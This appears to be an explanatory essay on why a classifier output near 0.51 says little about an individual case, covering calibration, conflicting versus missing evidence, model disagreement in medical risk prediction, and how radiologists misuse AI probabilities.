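# Why a classifier's 0.51 tells professionals so little, and what explanations of its uncertainty can add

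## What a classifier's 0.51 says and what it leaves out

A classifier is a computer model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. The input might be a chest X-ray, with the classes "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", or it might be a loan application or a news claim that a fact-checker is reviewing. Classifiers built on neural networks usually return a probability with the class, and that probability is often all the professional sees. A probability close to 0 or 1 is easy to act on, but one near 0.5 is harder because quite different situations can produce it. The evidence may point both ways, there may be hardly any evidence, or equally good models may produce different outputs from the same evidence.

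Explainable AI studies which parts of an input led a model to its output, and uncertainty quantification measures how far one can rely on that output. In *Position Paper*, an article on medical AI, Fan (2025) argues that the two fields have remained separate, with explanation methods leaving out how reliable a prediction is and uncertainty methods giving a score without a reason. Fan gives the example of a surgeon who wants to know whether the doubt comes from scarce data on similar patients, an artefact in the image, or the model itself.

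### From an input to a label

A neural network receives its input as a list of numbers, for an X-ray the brightness of each pixel. Each unit in the first layer (a "neuron") multiplies these numbers by its own weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The next layer does the same with the results, and so on. For a problem with two classes the last layer produces a single number *z*, the score, and the sigmoid function turns the score into a probability:

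*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 3 gives about 0.95, and a score of −3 gives about 0.05. The output 0.51 corresponds to a score of only 0.04. Solving the formula for *z* gives *z* = ln(*p*/(1−*p*)), so the score is the natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. A threshold then turns the probability into a label. With the threshold at 0.5, a patient at 0.51 gets "disease" and a patient at 0.49 gets "no disease".

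During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights in small steps until the outputs match the known answers on a large collection of labelled examples, so no engineer ever picks a weight for a medical reason. Older medical software used rules that a physician could read. In *CheXplain*, a design study on software for chest X-rays, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2020) contrast those systems with neural networks, whose many neurons in stacked layers make it hard or even impossible for a doctor to follow how a result came about. The network in their study, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays from 65,240 patients. Opacity means that a doctor could in principle inspect every weight in such a network and still have no idea why her patient got 0.51.

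### What calibration guarantees

A classifier is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 51 of every 100 patients who get 0.51 turn out to have the disease. Neural networks are not calibrated by default. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020), a report on a workshop with 33 participants from industry, non-profits and academia, warns that deep networks' probabilities can match the true ones poorly and are unreliable for inputs unlike the training data. But suppose the developers have corrected this and the 0.51 is calibrated.

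Calibration still only requires a score to match the rate of disease across a group. A network could give 0.51 to every patient in two groups of 100. In the first, each patient has a true risk of 51%. In the second, 51 patients certainly have the disease and 49 certainly do not. The network would be calibrated for both groups, even though details in the second group's scans would show who has the disease.

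Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, make the same point with a cancer classifier that outputs 0.6 for a group of people. One subgroup may consist entirely of cancer patients while only 20% of another have cancer. They write *Q* for the true probability given the whole input and *S* for the classifier's output. Calibration requires the average of *Q* among cases with output *S* to equal *S*, but it doesn't restrict how much *Q* varies around that average. They call the loss from this variation the grouping loss. For the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), the grouping loss is the variance of *Q* among cases that share an output. That variance is 0 for the patients with equal risks and 0.51 × 0.49, or about 0.25, for the patients with certain outcomes. The Brier score is about 0.25 for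 both groups, so a developer who checks calibration and the Brier score will see no difference between them.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimated lower bounds on the grouping loss and found it in existing vision and language networks, notably where the data had shifted away from the training data. A doctor could sort the patients whose outcomes are certain by getting a better reading of the same scans, but only a new kind of information would help with patients who all have a 51% risk.

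### Two strong findings that nearly cancel

The following patient and her figures are invented. Of the people who come in with her symptoms, 20% have the disease, which makes the odds 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Her scan has a shadow that appears in 80% of patients with the disease and 5% of patients without it. Dividing 80 by 5 gives the finding's likelihood ratio, 16: the shadow is 16 times as probable if the disease is present as if it is absent. Her blood test comes back normal, which happens in 13% of patients with the disease and 50% of those without, a likelihood ratio of 0.26. If the two findings are independent of each other, both among the sick and among the healthy, the odds simply multiply:

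0.25 × 16 × 0.26 = 1.04

Odds of 1.04 correspond to a probability of 1.04/2.04, or 0.51. The patient's probability would be 80% based on the scan alone and 6% based on the blood test alone.

Now take a patient at a specialist clinic where half of all referrals have the disease. He moved during the scan, the image is a blur with a likelihood ratio of 1.04, and nobody has drawn blood yet. His odds are 1 × 1.04, and he also gets 0.51. Almost nothing has moved the estimate from where it started. (The base rate matters here. With a base rate of 20%, a patient without evidence should get 0.20. A 0.51 on near-empty evidence turns up where about half the patients are sick, or where developers trained the network on equal numbers of sick and healthy people and never corrected for it.)

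Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *Signed Evidence Flow*, measure this contrast. Working with log-odds, which turn the product above into a sum, they add up everything that pushes toward the outcome (support) and everything that pushes against it (opposition). Conflict is twice the smaller total divided by the sum of both. For the woman with the shadow, counting the low base rate as opposition, support is 2.77 and opposition is 2.73, so conflict is 0.99 on a scale that ends at 1. For the man with the blurred scan, support is 0.04 and opposition is 0, so conflict is 0. Opoku and Banahene prove that a given net score (support minus opposition) fits any total amount of evidence at least as large as the net score, so the total can't be recovered from the 0.51.

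The results are mixed on whether conflict also signals error. Conflict helped rank likely errors on several tasks, even after accounting for confidence. In some finance tasks, though, the confident cases with *little* conflict were the riskier ones.

Counting the pieces of evidence for each class is another way to show the contrast. *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification* (2021) compares counts of 50 against 50 with counts of 1 against 1, both of which give a probability of 0.5. The paper's term for strong evidence on both sides is dissonance. Its term for a lack of evidence is vacuity, defined as a constant divided by the total evidence, so vacuity is fifty times as large for 1 against 1. *Binary classification models with "Uncertain" predictions* (Krstajic, Buturovic and colleagues, 2017) had already made the same distinction between a 0.5 that means "don't know" and one that means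 "50:50". It proposed a third label, "Uncertain", for both, which is a reasonable way to flag a case for more tests but doesn't identify which test to run.

### When equally good models disagree

Krstajic and colleagues took up the subject because of an annoyance in their own work. When they rebuilt a model from the same training data with the same settings, some test samples switched class. The training method made random choices, so a sample near 0.5 could fall above it in one build and below it in the next.

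A score's closeness to 0.5 was a poor guide to which predictions were unstable. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on half of a set of 324 chemical compounds, then retrained it many times, leaving out a different compound each time. The original model gave the drug memantine 0.70 and the drug indoramin 0.60. Across the retrained models, indoramin's score stayed between 0.54 and 0.67, but memantine's ranged from 0.42 to 0.75, so its label sometimes changed even though its original score was further from 0.5.

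An ensemble makes this kind of variation visible. It consists of several models trained for the same task, and its output is usually their average. To split the uncertainty of that average into parts, researchers use entropy, which for two classes is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1−*p*) log₂(1−*p*)

It is measured in bits, is highest at *p* = 0.5, where it equals 1, and falls to 0 at *p* = 0 and *p* = 1. The split is an identity:

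entropy of the average output = average entropy of the members + disagreement

Disagreement here has an exact meaning. It is the information about the outcome, in bits, that one would gain on average by learning which member of the ensemble is the right one. If all the members give the same probability, there is nothing to gain. Compare two ensembles of ten models with the same average:

| Outputs of the ten models | Average | Total entropy | Average entropy of members | Disagreement |
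|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 0.51, five at 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit | 0 bits |
| Five at 0.95, five at 0.07 | 0.51 | 1.00 bit | 0.33 bits | 0.67 bits |

In the split ensemble each model is fairly sure of itself, and the 0.51 describes none of them.

The usual reading treats the members' average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) define aleatoric uncertainty as noise in the process that generates the data, which more data of the same kind will not remove. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about the right model, which more data can in principle reduce. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) illustrates both with a coin you have just been handed. A thousand practice flips would settle whether the coin is fair, but the next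 flip of a fair coin would be as unpredictable as before. The ten models at 0.51 are like someone who knows the coin well. Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the split is a modelling convention, and *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) reports that its two parts are highly correlated in practice.

Even taken at face value, the entropy split does not separate the two invented patients. Ten well-trained networks could all return 0.51 for the woman whose scan and blood test clash, and all return 0.51 for the man with the blurred scan. Disagreement would be 0 bits in both cases. To tell these patients apart one has to look at the evidence, and comparing models will not do it. (Models in medicine do diverge on single patients, as the ovarian cancer case in the next section illustrates.)

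### When the number is enough

For some decisions, none of this matters. Suppose a missed disease is *L* times as bad as a needless test. For a patient with probability *p* of disease, skipping the test has an expected harm of *p* × *L*, and testing has an expected harm of 1 − *p*. Testing is better when the odds, *p*/(1−*p*), exceed 1/*L*, and the threshold is the probability at which they equal 1/*L*. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) uses the example of prostate biopsy. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer has a threshold of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and so treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

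With *L* = 19, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* gives the same ratio for sending a breast sample to an expert or for a confirming tissue test. At 0.51, the expected harm is 0.51 × 19 = 9.7 if the doctor skips the test and 0.49 if she does it, so she should test. This holds whether the evidence conflicts or is missing. It also holds if the 0.51 is the average of a split ensemble, since even the five models at 0.07 are above the threshold. If her patients are a mix of people who certainly have the disease and healthy people, and nobody can yet tell them apart, she should still test them all.

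The calculation requires someone to choose *L*. Vickers and colleagues note that a model that gives a risk of 40% cannot guide a decision if nobody can say whether 40% is high or low. A participant in the workshop that Bhatt and colleagues describe wanted clinicians to set such thresholds themselves, at least for rare diseases. If operating on a healthy patient would do as much harm as not operating on a sick one, *L* is 1 and the threshold is 50%. A score of 0.51 is then so close to the threshold that retraining the model could reverse the recommendation.

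### When a professional needs more than the number

A doctor who decides to test still has to choose the test, and the best choice may differ among patients who all score 0.51. For the man with the blurred scan, the obvious step is to repeat the scan. For the woman, a second scan of the same shadow may add little, and it makes more sense to look for a reason why two strong findings contradict each other. For a patient on whom the models disagree, a specialist who knows such cases might be able to determine which model to believe.

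Combining the output with other knowledge is harder still. If the doctor knows that the woman takes a drug that makes this blood test come back normal whether or not the disease is present, the test has a likelihood ratio of 1, the odds go back up to 4, and the risk is 80%. If the doctor instead recognises the shadow on the scan as a scar from an old operation, it would be there with or without the disease. Without the scan, the odds are 0.25 × 0.26 = 0.065 and the risk is 6%. She can make either correction only if she knows what went into the 0.51 and how much each finding counted. Otherwise she may also count a finding twice. If she doesn't realise that the classifier has already used the blood test and lowers her estimate because of it, she gets odds of 1.04 × 0.26 = 0.27, or a risk of 21%.

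Physicians ask for this sort of information without prompting from statisticians. Xie and colleagues surveyed 39 referring physicians (who order X-rays) and 38 radiologists (who read them). A third of the referring physicians said they would trust an AI radiologist, while 38 of the 39 were likely to trust a human one. Respondents wanted the AI's output explained with "probabilities" and "professional knowledge". The researchers then designed a prototype with three physicians, and in those sessions the probabilities caused confusion. When the output was 90%, the radiologist in the group asked "why is it not 100% sure?" and wanted to see what made up the gap, as well as the factors behind a probability, such as age and smoking history. A lung specialist proposed epidemiological figures as a baseline. In the invented patient's case, they were asking for the 0.25, the 16 and the 0.26.

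Three physicians are a small group, and the AI radiologist in the survey was hypothetical. Six people, two of them medical students, later tried a working version and were less enthusiastic than the three who had helped design it. They liked seeing prevalence and contributing factors next to a result, but most thought it ambitious to explain both the image and the clinical background, and they worried that the display might omit important factors. They found comparisons with other X-rays most helpful.

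### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation of a 0.51 is faithful to the degree that it describes what the model actually used and did, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a person. It can have either quality without the other. A printout of every weight in a network would be completely faithful but useless in a clinic. A paragraph on how the scan and the blood test conflict would persuade most doctors, even if the network had ignored the blood test.

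One can check that paragraph by feeding the network a neutral blood value and leaving everything else alone. If the normal blood result lowered the odds from 4 to 1.04, the output should rise from 0.51 to about 0.80. If it stays at 0.51, the explanation is wrong about the model, even if its medical reasoning is sound. Opoku and Banahene compute one version of their evidence terms this way, replacing one feature at a time with reference values and recording how much the score changes. Many explanation methods are applied only after a model is finished, and a participant in the workshop of Bhatt and colleagues doubted that anyone could trust such explanations to reflect the model's inner workings. Asking users whether they find an explanation convincing will not resolve that doubt.

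The CheXplain trial is a good example of why. Shown only the network's results, five of the six participants could not say how the AI had reached them. After using the prototype, all six could give an explanation, which Xie and colleagues count as a gain in understanding. But the participants said the AI had compared the X-ray with normal and abnormal images and with the patient's earlier ones, when CheXpert takes only a single X-ray as input. The design team had put the earlier images on the screen to help the physicians judge the result, and had written some of the other supporting material by hand from medical guidelines. Xie and colleagues do report that two participants mistakenly thought the AI had also analysed the earlier images.

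## How one patient's ovarian cancer risk changes from model to model

Real models can give one patient risk estimates as far apart as those in the previous section's invented ensemble, where five models gave 0.95 and five gave 0.07. *Towards Trustworthy Patient-level Predictions* (Steyerberg, 2026) describes an ovarian cancer study, first released in June 2025, in which Steyerberg and his colleagues trained 59,400 models and used each one to estimate the risk of cancer for the same 100 patients.

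All 100 patients had an ovarian tumour and were treated in Leuven, Belgium, and 49 of the tumours proved malignant. The models used six predictors: the patient's age, the tumour's size, its proportion of solid tissue, whether both sides had tumours, whether blood flowed through small outgrowths in the tumour, and the level of CA125, a blood protein that tends to rise with ovarian cancer. For training, the researchers had records of roughly 1,000 other patients from each of three cities, Leuven, Malmö and Rome. They also generated 100,000 artificial patients per city, designed to resemble the real ones, to see what larger samples would change.

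### Where the 59,400 models came from

The researchers used 33 modelling methods, none of them a neural network. Twenty-seven were versions of logistic regression, which adds up weighted findings and passes the sum through the sigmoid function. The other six used decision trees, either in a random forest, which averages many trees, or in XGBoost, which adds trees one at a time, each correcting errors that the earlier ones left. The researchers made six versions of the data by measuring tumour size as either diameter or volume and filling in missing CA125 values in three ways. They trained on patients from one of the three cities at a time and repeated everything on 100 random training samples, which produced 59,400 models (33 × 6 × 3 × 100).

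These variations represent three sources of epistemic uncertainty. Estimation uncertainty arises because a training sample is finite, so another sample of the same size would give a somewhat different model. Model uncertainty arises because nobody knows the best way to build the model. Applicability uncertainty arises because hospitals measure things differently and see different patients.

The models were good by the usual standard. Given one patient with cancer and one without, the average model assigned the higher risk to the one with cancer 92% of the time. But the estimates for an individual patient varied widely from model to model. With training samples of 400, the middle 95% of a patient's estimates spanned 46 percentage points on average, and between 7 and 91 points depending on the patient. Doctors commonly use a risk of 10% as the threshold for operating. On average, 12% of the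 models disagreed with the majority about whether a patient's risk was above that threshold, and for some patients the models split evenly.

The next table shows the average width, in percentage points, of the same 95% range by source for models trained on artificial patients.

| What varied | Estimates per patient | Training sample of 400 | Training sample of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training sample (logistic regression) | 100 | 22 | 4 |
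| Training sample (random forest) | 100 | 26 | 17 |
| Way of building the model | 33 | 22 | 18 |
| Measurements and missing values (logistic regression) | 6 | 11 | 9 |
| City (logistic regression) | 3 | 15 | 11 |
| Everything | 59,400 | 46 | 39 |

For logistic regression, more data nearly removes estimation uncertainty but leaves most of the other uncertainty. A conventional confidence interval covers only the first row, so with 10,000 training patients it would be about 4 points wide, while the full spread is 39. The researchers conclude that model and applicability uncertainty can strongly dominate. This is less clear for random forests, where a new training sample still moved the estimates by 17 points. The rows are also based on very different numbers of estimates, and a range across three models tends to be narrower than a range across 100.

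The 46 points overstate how far *equally good* models disagree. Some of the 59,400 models were poor, and at the 10% threshold the worst would have led to worse decisions than operating on everybody. A third of the models also relied on filling in missing CA125 values with the median among patients with the same outcome, which a doctor can't do for a new patient whose outcome is still unknown.

### The reference class problem

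A model can be right about a population and still leave an individual's risk very open, because each patient belongs to many classes with different rates of cancer. In the training data, 37% of the Leuven patients had a malignant tumour, against 23% in Malmö and 51% in Rome. A woman with an ovarian tumour can be classed with patients in her city, patients of her age or patients with her CA125 level, among others. Philosophers call the question of which rate is hers the reference class problem.

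Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, traces this problem back to the logician John Venn, who wrote in 1866 that any individual belongs to an indefinite number of classes. Stern's main evidence is a comparison by Lemeshow and colleagues of two models that predict deaths in intensive care. On 11,320 patients, the two had similar calibration and were about equally good at separating those who died from those who survived. Their predictions differed by only 1 percentage point on average, but by more than 20 points for 19.8% of patients. One model used 12 risk factors and the other 13, with only three in common.

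Stern also gives an example with six patients, of whom only numbers 4, 5 and 6 will have an event such as a heart attack. A method that sorts the patients into a high-risk group with two events among three patients and a low-risk group with one among three is perfectly calibrated. Nine such methods are possible, because there are three ways to choose two of the three patients with events for the high-risk group and three ways to choose one of the three without. All nine perform identically, yet no patient lands in the same group every time. Each patient with an event is "high risk" under six methods and "low risk" under the other three.

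Stern concludes that a risk always depends on the factors someone chose to include, so a doctor should speak of the probability of a heart attack *given* certain risk factors. The invented woman from the previous section had a risk of 80% given her scan, 6% given her blood test and 51% given both. When one set of factors contains the other, one can prefer the risk based on the larger set, which here is the 51%, since it uses everything the doctor has. That doesn't help with the two intensive care models, because each used factors that the other lacked. Nor can anybody keep adding factors forever, because a class that matches a patient in every respect contains only her. Dekkers and Mulder (2020), in *When will individuals meet their personalized probabilities?*, go further and question whether individual risks exist in the sense that perfect personal prediction would require.

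Stern objects to treating such a model's output as a property of the patient, but not to using the models to allocate resources, where errors in both directions average out.

### Retraining the same model a hundred times

Models can disagree even when they use the same risk factors. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) kept the predictors fixed, retrained each kind of model 100 times, and compared its outputs for 10,000 test cases. In one set of runs, they drew new training data each time. In another, they changed only the random seed, which determines a network's starting weights and the order in which it processes the training cases.

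They propose two measures. The prediction interval width is the range covered by the middle 95% of a patient's outputs, as in the ovarian study. The decision flip rate is the share of pairs of retrained models that put the patient on opposite sides of a threshold. If 30 of 100 models put the patient on the "treat" side, 30 × 70 = 2,100 of the 4,950 pairs are split, so the flip rate is 42%.

Most of their figures come from simulated patients, whose true risks they knew. With 500 training cases, all the models were between 72% and 74% accurate. The widths below, in percentage points, are for patients with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5.

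| Model | New data, 500 cases | New data, 5,000 cases | New seed only, 500 cases | New seed only, 5,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no randomness in training | 26.0 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, random order of cases | 24.0 | 11.4 | 8.3 | 10.5 |
| Neural network with two hidden layers | 49.1 | 15.4 | 13.7 | 9.3 |

With the small sample, the network's outputs for a patient near 0.45 spread over a range almost twice as wide as logistic regression's, and the network was no more accurate. Miller and Blume call the effect of the seed comparable to that of new training data, but their figures only partly support this. For the network, the seed accounts for 13.7 points and new training data for 49.1 with 500 cases; with 5,000 cases, the figures are 9.3 and 15.4. The seed also affected logistic regression when its training involved random steps, and with 5,000 cases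 logistic regression varied slightly more than the network. The simulation probably favoured logistic regression, because Miller and Blume generated the patients' outcomes from a logistic model.

Miller and Blume also used data from GUSTO-I, a trial in heart attack patients, to predict death within 30 days. The networks were again less stable, but mostly for high-risk patients. The threshold was only 7%, so a patient whose estimates varied but stayed well above it would get the same recommendation every time. They recommend choosing the more stable model when accuracy is similar. This is sensible advice for a developer, but a stable model can still be consistently wrong about a patient.

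### Making two models agree

Data can sometimes give a clinician grounds for preferring one of two good models, although Stern's argument seems to leave none. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023) accept in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* that nobody can measure an individual's probability, but they argue that when two models disagree about many people, at least one can be improved. If one model gives every patient in a large group a risk at least 20 percentage points higher than the other does, the models' average risks for the group also differ by at least 20 points. At least one average must then differ from the group's actual rate by 10 points or more, and data can show which.

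Their procedure, Reconcile, needs fresh cases with known outcomes that neither model had in training. The user decides how big a difference counts as a disagreement and what share of patients may stay in dispute. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Find the patients on whom the models disagree, and divide them into those for whom model A gives the higher risk and those for whom model B does.
2. In each group, compare each model's average risk with the actual rate. Of these four comparisons, pick the one with the largest squared error multiplied by the group's share of all patients.
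3. Shift that model's output for everyone in that group by the same amount, so that its average matches the actual rate.
4. Repeat until few enough patients remain in dispute.

Apart from rounding, each shift lowers the model's Brier score by exactly the amount from step 2. A Brier score can't fall below zero, so the process has to end.

Stern's six patients make a good test. Suppose each represents a thousand identical people, so that we can measure the rates, and a difference of 0.15 counts as a disagreement. Method A puts patients 1, 4 and 5 in the high-risk group, and method B puts patients 2, 4 and 6 there.

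| Patients | Actual rate | A before | B before | Both after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 2 and 6 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Both models have improved, with Brier scores down from 0.222 to 0.204. But every patient the models disagreed about now has a risk of 0.50, even though patients 5 and 6 will certainly have the event and patients 1 and 2 certainly won't. A doctor who sees only the reconciled output can't see that disagreement, which was the only sign that these patients' risks were unsettled.

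Roth and colleagues state that they guarantee only agreement between models, not truth, and reconciling with a third model can change the predictions again. Suppose method C puts patients 3, 5 and 6 in the high-risk group. Reconciling with C raises the predicted risk for patients 5 and 6 to 0.72 and lowers it for patients 1 and 2 to 0.28, all in the right direction. The Brier score drops to 0.154, so the predictions are better on average. But the prediction for patient 4, who will have the event, gets worse, because her predicted risk falls from 0.67 to 0.44.

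Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues ran this procedure 4,517 times on pairs of models for tasks such as predicting income or credit risk (*Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, 2025). It never took more than seven rounds, and disagreement nearly always fell to zero. They used no clinical data and no neural networks. When they reconciled a set of models one after another, the order affected the result. On one income dataset, two orders gave final errors of 0.155 and 0.146.

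For patients whose risk remains in dispute, Roth and colleagues suggest consulting a panel of experts, which is practical if there are few such patients, or giving them the benefit of the doubt. The second suggestion suits a parole hearing better than an ovarian tumour, because a low risk estimate does not help a woman who has cancer. A hospital would also need a lot of its own data. In a sample of 100 patients, a disputed group of 5% is five people, too few to show that either model is wrong. Reconcile also assumes that both sides agree on which population matters and how to measure it, but Leuven, Malmö and Rome differ on both.

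### What a range would add to 0.51

Suppose the clinician sees 0.51 together with the range of outputs from many reasonable models. If the range is 0.45 to 0.57, every output is far above the 10% threshold for surgery, so the choice of model doesn't affect the decision. If it is 0.07 to 0.95, some models give a risk below the threshold, which favors not operating, and she has a reason to get a second opinion before she talks to the patient about a "51% risk". Steyerberg still holds that decisions are better with individual estimates than without them, but he urges great caution in interpreting the estimates.

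He also mentions a more intuitive format, the number of "patients like you" that a prediction is effectively based on. In *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues developed a way to estimate this number for machine learning models, and they point out that a model may be certain enough for some patients but not for others. However, the number reflects only estimation uncertainty, which shrank to 4 points for logistic regression in the ovarian study.

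A range covers only the variations that someone thought to try, and Steyerberg considers a complete count impossible. A narrow range also doesn't distinguish the two invented patients, and a wide one doesn't show why the estimates differ. If a patient's estimates differ mainly because her CA125 value is missing and the models fill it in differently, a blood test could settle much of the disagreement. It won't help if they differ because some models learned from patients in Rome and others from patients in Malmö. To find the cause, someone has to sort her estimates by the choices behind them.

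## What radiologists did with an uncertain AI probability

A doctor who gets a 0.51 from a classifier usually has to combine it with her own opinion. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how well 227 professional radiologists do this. On average, the radiologists did no better with an AI's probabilities than without them, and they did worse when the AI's output was in the middle range.

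### Four ways to read an X-ray

The radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 former Stanford patients. The researchers showed them the image either alone or with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and lab results), or both. For each possible finding, the radiologists set a slider to the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs that may be fluid, pus or blood) and any abnormality of the heart and the centre of the chest.

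The AI was CheXpert, a neural network that uses only the X-ray, not the clinical history. It is an academic model from 2019, so its performance is weak evidence about newer systems. Before the experiment, participants saw figures on its accuracy and 50 sample X-rays with its outputs, and had to pass a short quiz. During the experiment, they got a list of probabilities without explanations.

Agarwal and colleagues ran three versions of the experiment. In the largest, 159 radiologists read 15 patients in each condition and never saw a patient twice. In another, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so they would forget the earlier ones. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The two smaller versions show how a radiologist's opinion of the same patient changes when she sees the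 AI's output.

Many chest findings have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five chest specialists from Mount Sinai. Each specialist had the patient's history and gave a probability for every finding in every patient. A finding counted as present if the panel's average was above 0.5.

Given one patient with a finding and one without, the AI gave the higher probability to the patient with the finding 85% of the time, which put it ahead of 78% of the radiologists. That rank depends on using the panel of five specialists as the standard. When the researchers instead used the average opinion of the other participants, the AI dropped to between the 43rd and 48th percentile. I don't think either standard is obviously right, because the specialists know more about chests but there are only five of them, and the participants may share habits that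 the AI lacks. By both standards, access to the AI did not improve the average radiologist's performance.

### Better at the low end, worse in the middle

The researchers measured performance as the gap between a radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict, scored as 1 for present and 0 for absent. With only the X-ray, the average gap was 0.226. The clinical history narrowed it by 0.009, or 4%. The AI's probabilities widened it by 0.003, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. When radiologists could see the AI's probabilities, their own moved about 18% closer to them, so they hadn't ignored the AI. They also took 4% longer when they could see them.

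Seeing the AI's output made little difference on average because it helped in some cases and hurt in others. When the output was below 0.2, seeing it brought the radiologists closer to the panel. When it was in the middle range, seeing it moved them further away, and they made more wrong decisions about follow-up. There were too few patients above 0.8 to tell. Extra information can't hurt an ideal reasoner on average, because she can always ignore it, so the radiologists must have been combining the AI's output with their own reading in the wrong way.

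Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the cases by what the radiologists thought without the AI. The AI helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were confident that a finding was absent. This result is weaker evidence, because someone who is very sure on one reading will tend to be a little less sure on the next, even without an AI, and that alone would produce some of the pattern.

Individual radiologists differed a lot, and 48% of them did improve on the two main findings. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalysed the same radiologists' readings for 15 findings, counting a reading as correct if it fell on the same side of 0.5 as the panel's average. Accuracy rose from 90.09% without the AI to 90.61% with it. Radiologists who were less accurate on their own gained more. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose average confidence was closer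 to their accuracy gained more. These are correlations, so they don't show that training radiologists to judge their own confidence better would help them use an AI.

### Counting one opacity twice

To find out what was going wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how a radiologist updates her opinion. It works with log-odds:

log-odds after seeing the AI = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log-odds from her own reading)

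The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of its output's likelihood ratio. An ideal reasoner gives the AI's evidence a weight of *b* = 1 and her own reading a weight of *d* = 1, and she counts only what the output adds to what she already knows. A radiologist can depart from this by giving the AI too little weight compared with her own reading (*b* < *d*). She can also use the AI's likelihood ratio as if the output were independent of her own reading, even though both come from the same image.

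The researchers had 11,420 pairs of opinions, one formed with the AI and one without. To estimate what each output added, they trained a separate model to predict the panel's verdict from the radiologist's unaided probabilities and the AI's. They then compared versions of the updating model. The version in which radiologists ignore the overlap fit best by a wide margin, with *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, and these estimates indicate that the radiologists made both mistakes.

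Only the second mistake, ignoring the overlap, can explain the harm in the middle range. If a radiologist weighs her own reading correctly but gives the AI too little weight, she adjusts her estimate in the right direction, but not far enough, so any resulting change in her decision is an improvement. Ignoring the overlap can make her adjust too far, as in the following invented case.

Of the patients a radiologist sees, 20% have the disease, so the odds are 0.25. She notices an opacity with a likelihood ratio of 4, which brings the odds to 1 and the probability to 0.50. The AI then outputs 0.51, and the same opacity is what produced it. An output of 0.51 means odds of 1.04. Compared with the starting odds of 0.25, that is a likelihood ratio of 4.16. If she treats this as a second, independent finding, she gets

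0.25 × 4 × 4.16 = 4.16

or a probability of 0.81. But there is still only one opacity, and she had already counted it. The right answer is about 0.50.

An output of 0.51 is fairly strong evidence of disease when the base rate is 20%, even though it looks noncommittal. Even an output of 0.35 has a likelihood ratio of about 2. In the experiment, the panel identified the two main findings in about 15% of cases, and the radiologists raised their probabilities on average when they saw an output between 0.2 and 0.6.

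Ignoring the overlap can make a radiologist update in the wrong direction. Suppose an opacity is so clear that she puts the probability of disease at 0.80, and the AI outputs 0.40. Taken alone, 0.40 is evidence for the disease, because it is double the base rate. But if the AI normally gives a much higher output for an opacity this clear, the 0.40 should make her less sure. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that taking the AI's output at face value implied an update in the wrong direction in 22.5% of cases. In those cases, seeing the output widened the gap between the radiologists' assessments and the panel's by 0.042.

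With the estimated weights, the radiologist at 0.50 would move to 0.59 rather than 0.81. Her own log-odds are 0, and the AI adds 0.26 × ln 4.16 = 0.37, for a total of 0.37.

| How she combines her 0.50 with the AI's 0.51 | Result |
|---|---|
| She recognises that both come from one opacity | 0.50 |
| She treats them as independent and gives the AI the estimated weight | 0.59 |
| She treats them as independent and gives the AI full weight | 0.81 |

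So the two mistakes partly cancel in this case: giving the AI too little weight limits the damage from counting the opacity twice.

I trust the finding of double counting more than the finding of underweighting. When Agarwal and colleagues corrected the radiologists' own probabilities for poor calibration before estimating the weights, they got nearly equal values, *b* = 0.60 and *d* = 0.64. The version that ignores the overlap still fitted best. With the new weights, the radiologist in the example would end up at 0.70.

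A probability of 0.81 would be correct if the AI had responded to a faint second shadow that the radiologist had missed, and if the two shadows were independent signs of the disease. Then she should multiply. But she would see 0.50 and 0.51 in either case, so she couldn't tell from the numbers whether to multiply.

### Giving each case to one reader

If radiologists are bad at combining their own judgment with the AI's, a hospital could stop asking them to. Agarwal and colleagues worked out a policy that uses the AI's output to assign each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the output. The policy weighs the radiologist's fee, about $10 a patient, against the harm from mistakes. It counts a false alarm half as much as a missed finding, the median ratio the researchers inferred from the radiologists' own recommendations.

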